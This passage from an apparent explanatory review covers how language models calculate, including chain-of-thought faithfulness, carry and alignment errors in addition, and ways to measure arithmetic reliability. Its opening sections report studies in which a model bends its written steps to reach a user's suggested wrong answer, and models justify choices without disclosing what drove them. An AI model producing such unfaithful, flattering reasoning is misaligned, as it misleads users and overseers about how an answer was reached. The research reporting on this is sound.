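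In the last case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but this time the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model worked backwards from that answer, dividing 4 by 5 and giving the result, 0.8, as the cosine. The true cosine is about 0.755 (with the angle in radians), which gives about 3.78 when multiplied by 5.

The researchers tested this account by suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for dividing by 5, which moved the model away from 0.8. They also varied the user's suggested answer. In the cosine problem, the model's steps consistently led to whatever number the user had given. In the square root problem, the model always reached 8 and the correct final answer, despite some second-guessing.

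A reader could not have told these cases apart by how convincing the steps sounded. But three selected examples can't show how often each kind occurs. The researchers call the setting somewhat artificial, and they had a clear idea beforehand of what they would find. Their method also doesn't explain why the model used the suggested answer.

Similar omissions occur outside arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which changing the order of multiple-choice options lowered models' accuracy by as much as 36 percent. The models never mentioned the order in their explanations and justified whichever option they had picked.

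### Answers computed along the way

The cosine example shows that steps can agree with an answer without being faithful, since 5 × 0.8 is 4. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) defines a stronger test, which is to change a written step and see whether the answer changes with it. Suppose a model working out (2 + 3) × 4 has written "5 × 4", and a researcher changes the 5 to a 6. The model will answer 24 if it relies on the written step, but will still answer 20 if it ignores the step and works from the question.

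Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for the answer inside the model instead. They used small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", where every value is a single digit. For this one, the models wrote out the steps B = 5, A = 1 + 5 and A = 6. The researchers trained probes to read the values of A and B from the model's internal activity at each point in the text.

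Before the steps began, the probes read A correctly in only 18 to 26 percent of cases, depending on the model. Once the steps were under way, they read both values correctly more than 93 percent of the time in all nine models, which ranged from 3 to 34 billion parameters. The probes could usually read a value a few tokens before the model wrote it. When a puzzle included a variable that the answer didn't depend on, the probes could never read its value reliably.

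A probe can't show that the model uses a value, so the researchers also copied internal activity from one puzzle into another, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B. Copying it into the written steps could change the final answer to that of the puzzle it came from, but copying it into the question had little effect. Each step depended mostly on the lines just before it. The researchers conclude that in these puzzles, the models computed their answers while writing the steps, and that the steps faithfully reflected the computation.

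These puzzles were chosen because they seem to require written steps, and the models had seen three worked examples of the format. The result might not carry over to questions a model can answer at once. Kudo and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a probe could predict a model's answers to sports questions, which need only remembered facts, before the model began its reasoning. The probe did poorly on a logic task that required several steps.

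Liu (2026), in *The Readout Shortcut*, found a simpler dependence in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. On 500 school word problems, their final answer matched the last number in their working 96 to 97 percent of the time. Even their wrong answers matched it more than 90 percent of the time.

Liu then edited the working for problems the models had solved. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers for the two models that copied most readily.

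| Change to the working | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.6% |
| Intermediate numbers wrong, answer correct | 100% | 99.1% |
| Intermediate numbers correct, answer replaced by a wrong number | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| Intermediate numbers correct, text cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% |

As the last row shows, the models could sometimes finish the calculation themselves, but they rarely did so when there was a number to copy. Both models copied a wrong number almost 90 percent of the time when it followed "the answer is", but only 21 to 34 percent of the time when it followed "Note:". Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were more selective, rejecting planted numbers at least 70 percent of the time.

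These results are compatible with those of Kudo and colleagues. In both studies, the final answer depended mostly on the text just before it, although the last line of Kudo's puzzles still contained a sum to work out, while the working in Liu's problems already contained the answer. Liu tested only this last stage and makes no claim about how the models produced the earlier steps.

The most useful distinction may be whether the model needs the steps. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises research in which reasoning tended to be faithful if the model couldn't do the task without it. It also cites work by Boppana and colleagues on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. If so, the steps for 36 + 59 may play no part in the calculation even in a strong model, while those for a long multiplication probably do. Need alone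 isn't enough, though, because in the cosine case the model needed a step that it couldn't perform.

There is less evidence on current reasoning models, which companies train to write long working before they answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites tests from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed a hint in the question without mentioning it. The 2025 tests were on reasoning models. But Haiku and the models in Kudo's and Liu's main experiments all date from 2024, and none of these studies traced arithmetic inside a current frontier model.

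### Why writing steps improves accuracy

Addition shows why written steps help, because researchers know fairly precisely what some models fail to do without them. In their study of the lookahead limit, Baeumel and colleagues found that models writing a sum from left to right look only one column ahead for a carry.

In one description of how a model adds, it uses the total t of the next column to the right before writing each digit. When the model adds two numbers, that column receives a carry of 0 or 1, so it passes on either ⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + 1) / 10⌋. If the two values are equal, t determines the carry. If they differ, the model has to guess.

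- In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13. Both 13 and 14 give a carry of 1, so the first digit of the answer must be 4.
- In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the model has to guess between 3 and 4.

To test the rule, the researchers gave Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models five sets of 100 sums, with a different pattern of carries in each set. The models generally had trouble with the first digit only in the two sets where the tens added up to 9. Llama 3 writes numbers in three-digit tokens, but its 8B and 70B versions had the same problem at the boundary between tokens. They did badly on sums like 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, where the carry into the thousands begins in the tens.

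Baeumel and colleagues also found where this information comes from in Gemma 2 9B. They took the activity of the model's tens-digit neurons during 347 + 482, where the tens produce a carry, and inserted it while the model was adding 347 + 231 = 578, where they do not. The model's probability of writing 5 as the first digit fell by about 50 percentage points, and its probability of writing 6 rose by almost as much.

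The limit matters more for longer lists of numbers. With four numbers, a column can receive a carry of up to 3, so the model has to guess whenever the column's own total ends in 7, 8 or 9. For random digits, this happens three times in ten, compared with once in ten for two numbers. The models' accuracy on the first digit fell as the lists grew longer, staying close to the maximum that the rule predicts except on the longest lists, where it was even lower.

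A model that writes out the columns from right to left doesn't need to look ahead, because each carry is already in the text. This explanation is an inference from Baeumel and colleagues' results, since they did not test written steps. But they cite work by Zhang-Li and colleagues, who found that making models calculate from right to left improves their arithmetic.

Not all written working helps in this way. A model that writes "147 + 255 = 402" as one line of a longer solution still has to produce the 4 before the other digits. That line is in effect a direct answer, and the model may reach it by the same internal shortcuts it uses when it shows no working. Even faithful working shows only which results the model combined, not how it computed each one.

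### What longer reasoning gains and costs

Ni's comparison of Gemini 3 at its minimal and high settings also shows how longer hidden working affects accuracy.

| Task | Minimal | High |
|---|---|---|
| Basic number tasks, familiar lengths | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| Basic number tasks, longer numbers | 63.4% | 85.0% |
| Arithmetic questions from another benchmark | 77.0% | 77.2% |
| School word problems with changed numbers | 26.4% | 78.2% |
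| The same, with an added clause | 10.5% | 56.3% |

On longer numbers, which have more carries to keep track of, longer reasoning improved calculation and digit handling by 28.7 percentage points, but improved tasks such as comparing numbers or converting formats by only 9.3. Ni's explanation is that written steps act as working memory but can't change how the model reads the numbers in the question.

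On numbers of familiar length, the high setting made the model less accurate. Ni attributes this to "overthinking", where extra reasoning introduces mistakes into a task the model already does well. The high setting also used 21.3 times as many tokens per request, counting those in the question, so users spend more money and wait longer.

This comparison has some weaknesses. Replies at the minimal setting were far longer than needed to state a number, so they were not pure direct answers. Some word-problem results are also odd. Gemini 3 scored only 26.4 percent at the minimal setting, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the added clause than without it (85.5 against 75.7 percent), although the clause should make the problems harder. The scores may partly reflect the format of the answers. The large gain on longer numbers fits what is known about carries, but the loss on familiar lengths comes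 from a single model and needs confirmation.

### Recomputing the steps

Written working is useful even when nobody knows whether it is faithful, because anyone can recompute it. If the set-up and every step are correct, so is the result, however the model arrived at it. Haiku's explanation of 95 is sound when checked this way, although it misdescribes what the model did. Checking the steps that led to the user's 4 exposes an error, since any calculator shows that the cosine of 23423 is not 0.8.

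For the shopper's bill, recomputing each line of the working would reveal a calculation error, and comparing the last line with the total in the reply would reveal a reporting error. A set-up error is harder to find. If the working contains 127 × 0.91 = 115.57, the arithmetic is correct, and the reader has to compare the formula with the question to notice that the shopper wasn't offered 9 percent off. The reader couldn't make that comparison if the reply gave only the total.

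Recomputing a model's working checks only the steps it has written down. If the working jumps from the prices to the total, or the app shows only a summary, the reader has to fill in the missing steps. Only the surrounding software's record of the tool call can confirm a statement such as "I used a calculator", because there is nothing in it to recompute.

Using the working to diagnose a mistake is also risky. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* cites cases in which models made errors in their written steps but still gave the right answer, which suggests that they used some computation they hadn't written down. When Llama 3.2 3B gave wrong answers, Kudo and colleagues' probes often showed that the correct value had been present in the model's activity at an earlier step. A developer who read only the text would see a failed addition, even though the model may have had the right sum earlier.

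## What mistakes do models make in arithmetic?

When language models get a sum wrong, they have usually carried where they shouldn't, missed a carry, or added digits from different columns. These errors fit what is known about the models' internal methods. The most detailed catalogue is in *AI-rithmetic*, which Bie and colleagues at Google published in February 2026.

### Ten thousand additions

The researchers drew 100 pairs of random numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked each model, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They graded leniently, removing commas and counting a reply as correct if any run of digits in it matched the sum. Long sums produce enough mistakes to study, though few people need to add 100-digit numbers.

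All the models that worked without code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits. Misalignment errors and close carry errors account for most of the wrong answers.

| Developer | Model | Share of its mistakes that are misalignment or close carry errors |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
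| Google | Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made close carry errors, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. More than a third of GPT-5's mistakes were of neither type. Some models also produced runaway answers, which had at least 1.5 times as many digits as the true sum and sometimes thousands of digits.

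These models date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can write hidden working before they reply, so they may have made some of their mistakes in those steps, even though the prompt asked for only the answer.

### Misaligned numbers

In a misalignment error, the model adds two numbers as if one of them had slipped sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011. If the first number slips one place to the left, the sum becomes

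5,555,550 + 123,456 = 5,679,006.

Bie and colleagues tried every shift of up to 10 places in either direction. They counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of a shifted sum, so any answer beginning with 567900 would count here. They used only the first six digits because models tend to make further mistakes as they go on. There are at most 20 shifted sums and about a million possible six-digit beginnings, so a random answer would match about 0.002 percent of the time.

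The Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted a number by one place, and Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o usually by three. Their number tokens are also one and three digits long, respectively, so the typical shift is one token. In every model except GPT-5, the number shifted left was nearly always the first, as if it were the longer of the two. The researchers suggest that this comes from the training text, where people often write the longer number first.

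Tokens probably also explain why GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its software groups digits in threes from the left, so a 60-digit number splits evenly into 20 tokens, but a 61-digit number has one digit left over at the end and a 62-digit number has two. GPT-5 therefore has to handle three systems of place value, two of which include a shorter token.

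Misalignment errors also rose and fell in steps of three digits in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, but not in the models that read one digit per token. However, the one-digit models made more misalignment errors overall. Longer tokens may help keep numbers aligned, while mixing tokens of different lengths may cause errors. The models also differ in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that tokenization is the cause. *Tokenization counts* provides better evidence that grouping matters. In its experiments, GPT-4 became more accurate when separators forced it to group digits from the right.

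### Close carries

A close carry occurs at a column that adds up to 9 or 10, including any carry that arrives from the right. A column of 9 just misses passing on a carry, and a column of 10 only just produces one. There are two ways to get this wrong:

- In 256 + 142 = 398, the tens add up to 9. A model that carries anyway starts its answer with a 4, and if the other digits are right, it writes 498.
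- In 147 + 255 = 402, the tens add up to 10 with the carry from the units. A model that misses the carry into the hundreds starts with a 3 and writes 302.

To find these errors, Bie and colleagues compared each answer with the true sum from left to right and examined only the first wrong digit. They counted the mistake if that digit was 1 too high and the column to its right added up to 9, or if it was 1 too low and that column added up to 10. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, and only one of the nine possible wrong digits fits each case, so about 2 percent of mistakes would fall in this category by chance. Mistakes at other columns, such as failing to carry from a column that adds up to 15, were much rarer.

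The researchers then asked whether one slip makes another more likely. Suppose that a model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, whatever happens at the others. A sum with n close carries then comes out right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of getting each close carry wrong, it will get a sum with 15 close carries right 86 percent of the time, since 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86.

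One test of whether slips are independent used sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many of these carries each model got right before its first slip. If each close carry has the same independent chance p of a slip, the chance of getting exactly i right and then failing is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The counts often followed this formula closely, most of all for Gemma 3 27B. Several models slipped less often at the last close carry, which fits their generally higher accuracy on the final digits. For the models it fits, the formula helps explain why they can handle nearly every carry correctly and still fail on long sums.

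### Why some carries fail more often

Under the lookahead rule of Baeumel and colleagues, close carries are difficult partly because a model has to guess whenever the digits in the next column add up to 9. Under this rule, every such guess has an even chance of being right.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, a paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, propose that the difficulty varies by degrees. In their account, a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down to a whole number. They call this quantity the carry potential. For any column, it is

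Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. This is the same as adding up everything to the right of the column and expressing the total in that column's units. The true carry is Φ rounded down.

In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. Together they make 140 + 11 = 151, or 1.51 hundreds, so the potential for the hundreds digit is 1.51 and the carry is 1.

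The model's estimate of Φ contains some random noise, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An error occurs when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of this is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(z) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is greater than z. The first term covers carries that come out too low, and the second covers carries that come out too high. The researchers call this the noisy quantisation model, since quantisation means turning a continuous value into a whole number.

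They tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads and writes one digit per token, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped the model at its first wrong digit, so every error they analysed followed a correct beginning. Errors were frequent when Φ was near a whole number and rare in between. The formula fitted best with σ at about 0.05, where it accounted for 80 percent of the variation in the error rate (R² = 0.80).

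With σ = 0.05, the formula gives very different risks for different columns:

- At Φ = 0.98, the first term is practically zero and the second is Q(0.02/0.05) = Q(0.4), or 34.5 percent. The hundreds column in 256 + 142 has this potential.
- At Φ = 0.90, the second term is Q(0.10/0.05) = Q(2), and the risk is 2.3 percent.
- At Φ = 1.51, the two terms are Q(10.2) and Q(9.8), which together are less than one in 10²².

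The last figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the formula covers only carries that are off by one. In one sample of 705 wrong digits, 93 percent were off by one and the rest had some other cause. The first and last digits of the answers also didn't follow the pattern.

The paper prints one real wrong answer that shows how such an error looks. The correct sum is

651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401 = 1,315,288,899,060,

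but the model wrote 1,315,289,000,060. The first wrong digit is in the millions, a 9 instead of an 8. To the right of the millions, the three numbers add up to 899,060, so the potential was about 0.90 and no carry was due. At a noise level of 0.05, the formula gives a slip like this about 2 percent of the time. The answer is too high by 101,000, less than one part in ten million.

### How far the noise explanation goes

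Because a good fit doesn't prove that the model represents a carry potential, Wen and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's internal activity directly, pushing it towards a higher or lower carry. In one case, with a potential of 1.96, the model had wrongly written 5 instead of 4, and a small push corrected it. In another, with a potential of 2.36, the model had rightly written 5, and changing the answer to 4 took a push about five times as strong. This is what one would expect if the model's activity places each case at some distance from a threshold. Wen and colleagues also report that much of the correct information can still be read from the activity when the model writes the wrong digit.

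The noise rose from 0.05 for sums of three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. Putting these values into the formula gives the following risks of a wrong carry.

| Carry potential | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 34.5% | 43.4% | 46.8% |
| 0.90 | 2.3% | 20.2% | 34.5% |
| 1.51 | practically 0 | 0.003% | 4.6% |

When a model adds five numbers, even the safest digit columns have a real risk of error. In this respect, adding up a receipt or a list of expenses is harder than adding two long numbers.

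The same pattern appeared in two other small models. The noise was about 0.05 in Qwen3-8B, tested on 12-digit numbers, and 0.07 in Gemma 3 4B, though the formula fitted somewhat less well, with an R² of about 0.7. All three models write one digit per token, so the formula may not apply to models with three-digit tokens, such as GPT-5.

The two research groups defined their terms separately but describe much the same columns. When two numbers are added, a column is a close carry exactly when the potential it passes to the left is at least 0.9 and less than 1.1. With noise of 0.05, nearly all the slips that the formula predicts fall in this range. Unlike the simple version of (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula also predicts that p is much higher in the middle of the range than at its edges.

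The lookahead rule and the noise formula are hard to tell apart by overall accuracy. For two random three-digit numbers, guessing whenever the tens digits add up to 9 would give the right first digit 95 percent of the time, and noise of 0.05 would give it about 96 percent of the time. Baeumel and colleagues observed 94.6 percent for Mistral-7B and 97.1 percent for Gemma-7B on bare sums, which doesn't favour either explanation. (They predicted 97.4 percent, but only by treating all 19 possible totals of two digits as equally likely, whereas 9 is the most common.)

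The two explanations can predict different error rates for the same sum. In 150 + 240 = 390, the tens digits add up to 9 and the units digits to 0, so the potential is 0.90. The lookahead rule predicts an error half the time, and the noise formula about 2 percent of the time. In Qwen3-4B, errors rise gradually as the potential nears a whole number, which supports the noise formula for that model. Mistral and the older Gemma models may use a cruder method.

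### Wrong products

Long multiplication also involves carrying, so the same noise might explain wrong products. In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues tested this explanation on five small open models. The models had to complete prompts such as "36 × 59 =", with factors of one to four digits, in at most ten tokens.

The formula for addition failed for products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B. Its best fit had an R² of −1.74, meaning it predicted the error rate worse than always guessing the average would have. One possible reason is that multiplication involves much larger carries. The carry potential stays below 3 when three numbers are added, but reaches 17 in 99 × 99. A product also requires several partial products, each with its own carries, and errors in these can combine. Carries still mattered, since the models generally did better on products that needed none.

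Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by an average of 1.1 percent. For 36 × 59 = 2124, that would be an error of about 23. A reader who checks only whether an answer looks about right would accept most of these wrong answers.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it wrote usually had the same parity as the correct one. This was true of 92.7 percent of its 3,542 wrong tens digits. Picking wrong digits at random would preserve parity only 44.4 percent of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity. If the correct answer is 2124, for example, this model is much more likely to make an error like 2144 than one like 2134.

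| Model | Correct products | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 60.8% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56.4% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50.4% | 67.9% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 28.8% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 45.2% |

Models outside the Qwen family didn't show the effect. Putting spaces between the digits made Llama process them one at a time but didn't produce the effect. Llama and Gemma got so few products right that they may have been close to guessing on the harder ones, which would hide any pattern. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference, because the smaller Qwen3.5 model got more products right than the larger one and preserved parity less often.

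The effect also depended on the column, and was much weaker in the units, where 89.8 percent of Qwen3.5-2B's wrong digits had the right parity, compared with 79.1 percent expected by chance. The chance figure is high because three quarters of the products in the test were even and the model favoured even digits in that column. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, which only the largest products reach, 64 and 85 percent of wrong digits were off by one, as in addition, and so had the wrong parity. GPT-5.2 also got one digit wrong by one when it gave 127 × 82 as 10314 instead of 10414. The parity pattern is best treated as a finding about a few small Qwen models.

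Larger models fail at multiplying longer numbers. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested models on the same multiplications presented as typed digits, number words, images and, where possible, speech. In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99 percent of the time, so most of the failures were calculation errors. With typed digits, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 fell to about 50 percent accuracy on problems about as hard as multiplying two four-digit numbers without zeros. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in that range and began to fail only at products such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also wrote at least ten times as many tokens as the other models.

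Writing out the steps can introduce a different mistake, leaving out a partial product. A model that splits 36 × 59 into 36 × 50 = 1800 and 36 × 9 = 324 must add both parts to get 2124. Balter and colleagues found such omissions after they trained two Qwen models to imitate particular written methods, which made the models worse overall. They found no dropped carries in the same answers.

### Tests of late-2026 models

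*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., November 2026) tested 18 recent models, without tools, on 544 tasks that most people find easy. The tasks come in groups of four similar versions, and the strictest score requires a model to get every version right on four attempts each. The mathematical and algorithmic category contains 40 of these groups, but only three are about basic arithmetic. The others involve tasks such as sorting lists or following exact rules.

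Longer reasoning made a large difference in this category. The table gives the share of groups that a model got entirely right.

| Model | Low reasoning effort | Highest effort tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% | 83.3% |

On the three arithmetic groups, higher effort raised the score by an average of 19.6 percentage points across all 18 models. Even the newest models are therefore much less reliable on simple symbolic tasks when they write out little of their working. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that at least one model from earlier in 2026 had failed, so the scores understate how well models do on everyday questions. The test also had only 12 arithmetic prompts, too few to show whether misalignment and close carries are still the main mistakes.

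The researchers found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake while following a simple procedure on text, most of them from small, fast models. In 42 of these cases, the model made a reporting error, meaning it worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

### Human slips and model slips

Language models misalign digits and miss carries, as schoolchildren do. Bie and colleagues describe both errors as failures in carrying out long addition. A child who forgot to carry could easily answer 302 for 147 + 255, instead of 402. The likeness is partly superficial, though, because models and children make these errors in different circumstances.

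- A person who works from right to left and forgets to carry can do so after any column that needs it. Models mostly fail at columns of 9 and 10, and they sometimes carry from a 9, where a person would have no reason to carry anything.
- People tend to misalign numbers of different lengths, or with different numbers of decimal places. The models misaligned numbers of exactly the same length.
- A person who adds on paper has no reason to do better with 60 digits than with 61, but GPT-5 does, because of how its software groups digits.

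A person who loses track while counting a long list is likely to be off by a few. But in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), once the lists were too long for Gemini 3.7 Flash to count reliably, 32 of its 47 wrong counts were exactly 100 too low, such as 197 for 297. The error also appeared when the model had to write the number in words, so a slip in writing the digits can't explain it. When asked for only the last digit of the count, the model was right in 233 of 240 cases. None of the other models compared made errors of a round hundred, although most of them counted shorter lists.

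Difficulty for people is a poor guide to difficulty for models. Kelly and colleagues gave an earlier, larger set of their tasks to people with pen and paper. The people were least accurate on the mathematical and algorithmic tasks, at 76 percent, and most accurate on tasks with images, at 84 percent. The order was reversed for the models. Only the order is comparable, because the people and the models faced somewhat different sets of tasks. Across narrower types of task, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the types people found easier tended to be harder for the models.

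## How can the reliability of a model's calculations be measured?

The simplest measure of a model's arithmetic is its accuracy, the share of test questions it answers correctly. A single accuracy figure can be misleading, because it depends on the size of the numbers, the wording of the prompt, and whether the model could use tools or write out its steps.

### One model, several scores

Sato shows the effect of number size with two open Qwen2.5 models, which have 7 and 72 billion parameters. They are about equally accurate at multiplying numbers up to 20 or up to 50. With numbers up to 99, the larger model gets 98.6 percent of products right and the smaller one 93.2 percent. A developer promoting the small model as a cheap replacement could hide this difference by testing only smaller numbers, and a tester could miss it by accident in the same way.

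Tools can matter even more. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 44 kinds of task, from adding lists of numbers to solving Sudoku puzzles. GPT-5 scored 83.6 percent with tools, ahead of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, at 76.0 percent. Without tools, GPT-5 scored 66.8 percent, which would have put it behind GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scored 82.0 percent with tools and 38.1 percent without them. A reader who saw only the scores with tools could conclude that GPT-5-nano calculates almost as well as GPT-5.

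### The zero-error horizon

In January 2026, Sato proposed measuring models by their zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model gets every single case right. For multiplication, the size of a × b is the larger of the two numbers. A horizon of 20 therefore means that the model gets all 400 products from 1 × 1 to 20 × 20 right, and at least one product involving 21 wrong. In symbols, if Tₙ is the set of all problems up to size n and C is the set of problems the model answers correctly, the horizon is

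max { n : Tₙ ⊆ C }.

The tester works through the problems in order of size until the model makes its first error, testing every problem rather than a sample. The prompt stays the same, and the model always writes its highest-scoring token, so the result doesn't depend on chance.

GPT-5.2's wrong answer to 127 × 82 came from a test of this kind. The model had got all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126 right, so its horizon is 126. A test of a few hundred random products could easily have missed this error. Anyone with access to the model can easily confirm the error by asking the same question.

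The horizon applies only to one kind of problem. Sato also asked GPT-5.2 whether strings of zeros and ones contain an even or odd number of ones. Its horizon on that task was 4, because it got the five-character string 11000 wrong.

The table compares accuracy and horizon for six Qwen2.5 models. The last column gives the lowest and highest horizon over five differently worded prompts.

| Parameters | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 | Horizon, main prompt | Horizon, five prompts |
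|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 75.9% | 20 | 10–20 |
| 3 billion | 79.3% | 15 | 9–15 |
| 7 billion | 93.2% | 22 | 21–22 |
| 14 billion | 97.1% | 26 | 26–43 |
| 32 billion | 98.6% | 33 | 33–46 |
| 72 billion | 98.6% | 42 | 40–45 |

The two largest models made 140 and 141 mistakes in 9,801 products, but these accuracy figures don't show where the mistakes were. The 32B model's mistakes started at 34 × 29, which it gave as 1006 instead of 986, while the 72B model made none until one of the numbers was 43. If the 72B model's mistakes were scattered at random, the chance of finding none among the 1,764 products of numbers up to 42 would be less than one in a hundred billion, so its mistakes must be concentrated among the larger numbers.

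However, the horizon also depends on the prompt. With a prompt to act as a calculator, the 32B model reached 46 and the 72B model only 40, reversing their order. Sato recommends testing several prompts and using the lowest result. Even that result may be too high, because a product may come up during a long conversation unlike any of the test prompts. Chatbots also often choose tokens partly at random, which the models in this test did not do.

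A single error can change the horizon drastically. If a model with a horizon of 100 is slightly modified and then gets one product involving 10 wrong, its horizon drops to 9. Sato considers this sensitivity useful in an alarm, but it makes the horizon a poor guide to how often a model fails. GPT-5.2's horizon would be the same whether it got nearly every product just beyond 126 right or got many of them wrong.

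Exhaustive testing also soon requires too much computation as the range of numbers grows. Testing every product of two numbers takes about a million calculations for numbers up to 999, and about a trillion for numbers up to 999,999. Sato found shortcuts that made the test up to about ten times faster on small models, partly by checking all the digits of an answer in one forward pass. Because the number of products grows with the square of the range, a tenfold speed-up extends the range only about threefold.

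### What an error-free sample proves

For larger numbers, a tester has to rely on a sample. Suppose a model answers n random problems without a mistake. If its true error rate is e, the chance of such a result is

(1 − e)ⁿ.

This chance falls to 5 percent when e is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. After 100 correct answers in a row, the error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and bringing the limit down to 0.1 percent takes 3,000. If the sample contains one mistake, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two mistakes to about 6.3/n.

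Published tests are often too small to establish high reliability. Bie and colleagues used 100 sums for each length, and Srivastava and colleagues gave commercial models 100 problems per task. These samples are large enough to show that a model is unreliable, but a perfect score on 100 problems would not rule out an error rate of one in 33.

The 3/n rule assumes that the test problems resemble the ones the model will get in use, but problems made from random numbers usually don't. For example, nine out of ten whole numbers below a million have six digits, whereas a shop's invoices contain many short and round numbers and long columns to add. The shop should therefore test the model on a random sample of its own invoices.

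The rule also assumes that each answer is an independent trial. Asking the same question 3,000 times measures only how consistently the model answers that question. Repeats are still useful if the model's answers vary. The strictest score in *Humanity's First Exam* requires 16 correct answers for each group of similar tasks, so a model that is right 95 percent of the time, independently on each attempt, would pass only 44 percent of these groups (0.95¹⁶ = 0.44).

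### How accuracy falls with length

Testing every length separately takes many problems, so a formula that predicts accuracy from length would be useful. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proposes one with only two adjustable parameters.

Each step of a long calculation depends on only a few tokens, such as two digits and a carry. One explanation for errors is that the model's attention also takes in a little information from irrelevant tokens. These disturbances add up over the length of the problem, and the model writes a wrong token if their total passes a threshold.

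The total disturbance has q components, which correspond roughly to the different wrong tokens the model might write. Each component follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation that grows in proportion to the length c. The second parameter, r, is a noise rate that compares the size of the disturbances with the threshold. The probability of a completely correct answer is then

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

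Here γ(x, y) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of tˣ⁻¹e⁻ᵗ from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. For q = 2, the first argument is 1, the integral is 1 − e⁻ʸ, and the formula reduces to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table shows the result for r = 0.0001. For comparison, the last column shows the result if each digit has the same independent chance of an error, with that chance set so that the two columns agree at length 50.

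| Length | Formula with q = 2 | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | practically 100% | 99.1% |
| 50 | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| 100 | 63.2% | 96.4% |
| 200 | 22.1% | 92.9% |
| 400 | 6.1% | 86.3% |

Under the formula, accuracy stays close to 100 percent as length increases, then drops steeply. At length 25, the model would make about one mistake in nine million problems, so no practical test at that length would give warning of the failures at length 100. If errors were independent, accuracy would decline much more gradually over this range.

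For very long problems, the second argument of γ is small, and e⁻ᵗ is close to 1 over the whole integral. So γ(x, y) is approximately yˣ/x, which gives

a ≈ (q/(2rc²))^(q/2) / Γ(q/2 + 1).

Accuracy therefore falls in proportion to c to the power −q. For q = 2, doubling the length eventually divides accuracy by four. If errors were independent, accuracy would fall exponentially, which is eventually faster, but in this example the two curves cross only at a length of about 31,000, where both accuracies are practically zero.

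### Testing the formula

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. All three could write out their reasoning before answering. The eight tasks included reversing a list, adding decimal and binary numbers, and multiplying 7,869 by numbers of increasing length. The researchers used about 200,000 prompts in total, usually 200 for each model and length. The formula matched the results well in nearly every case, and they report that a formula with independent errors did not. (Bie and colleagues' (1 − p)ⁿ model of carries does assume independence, but they asked for direct answers.)

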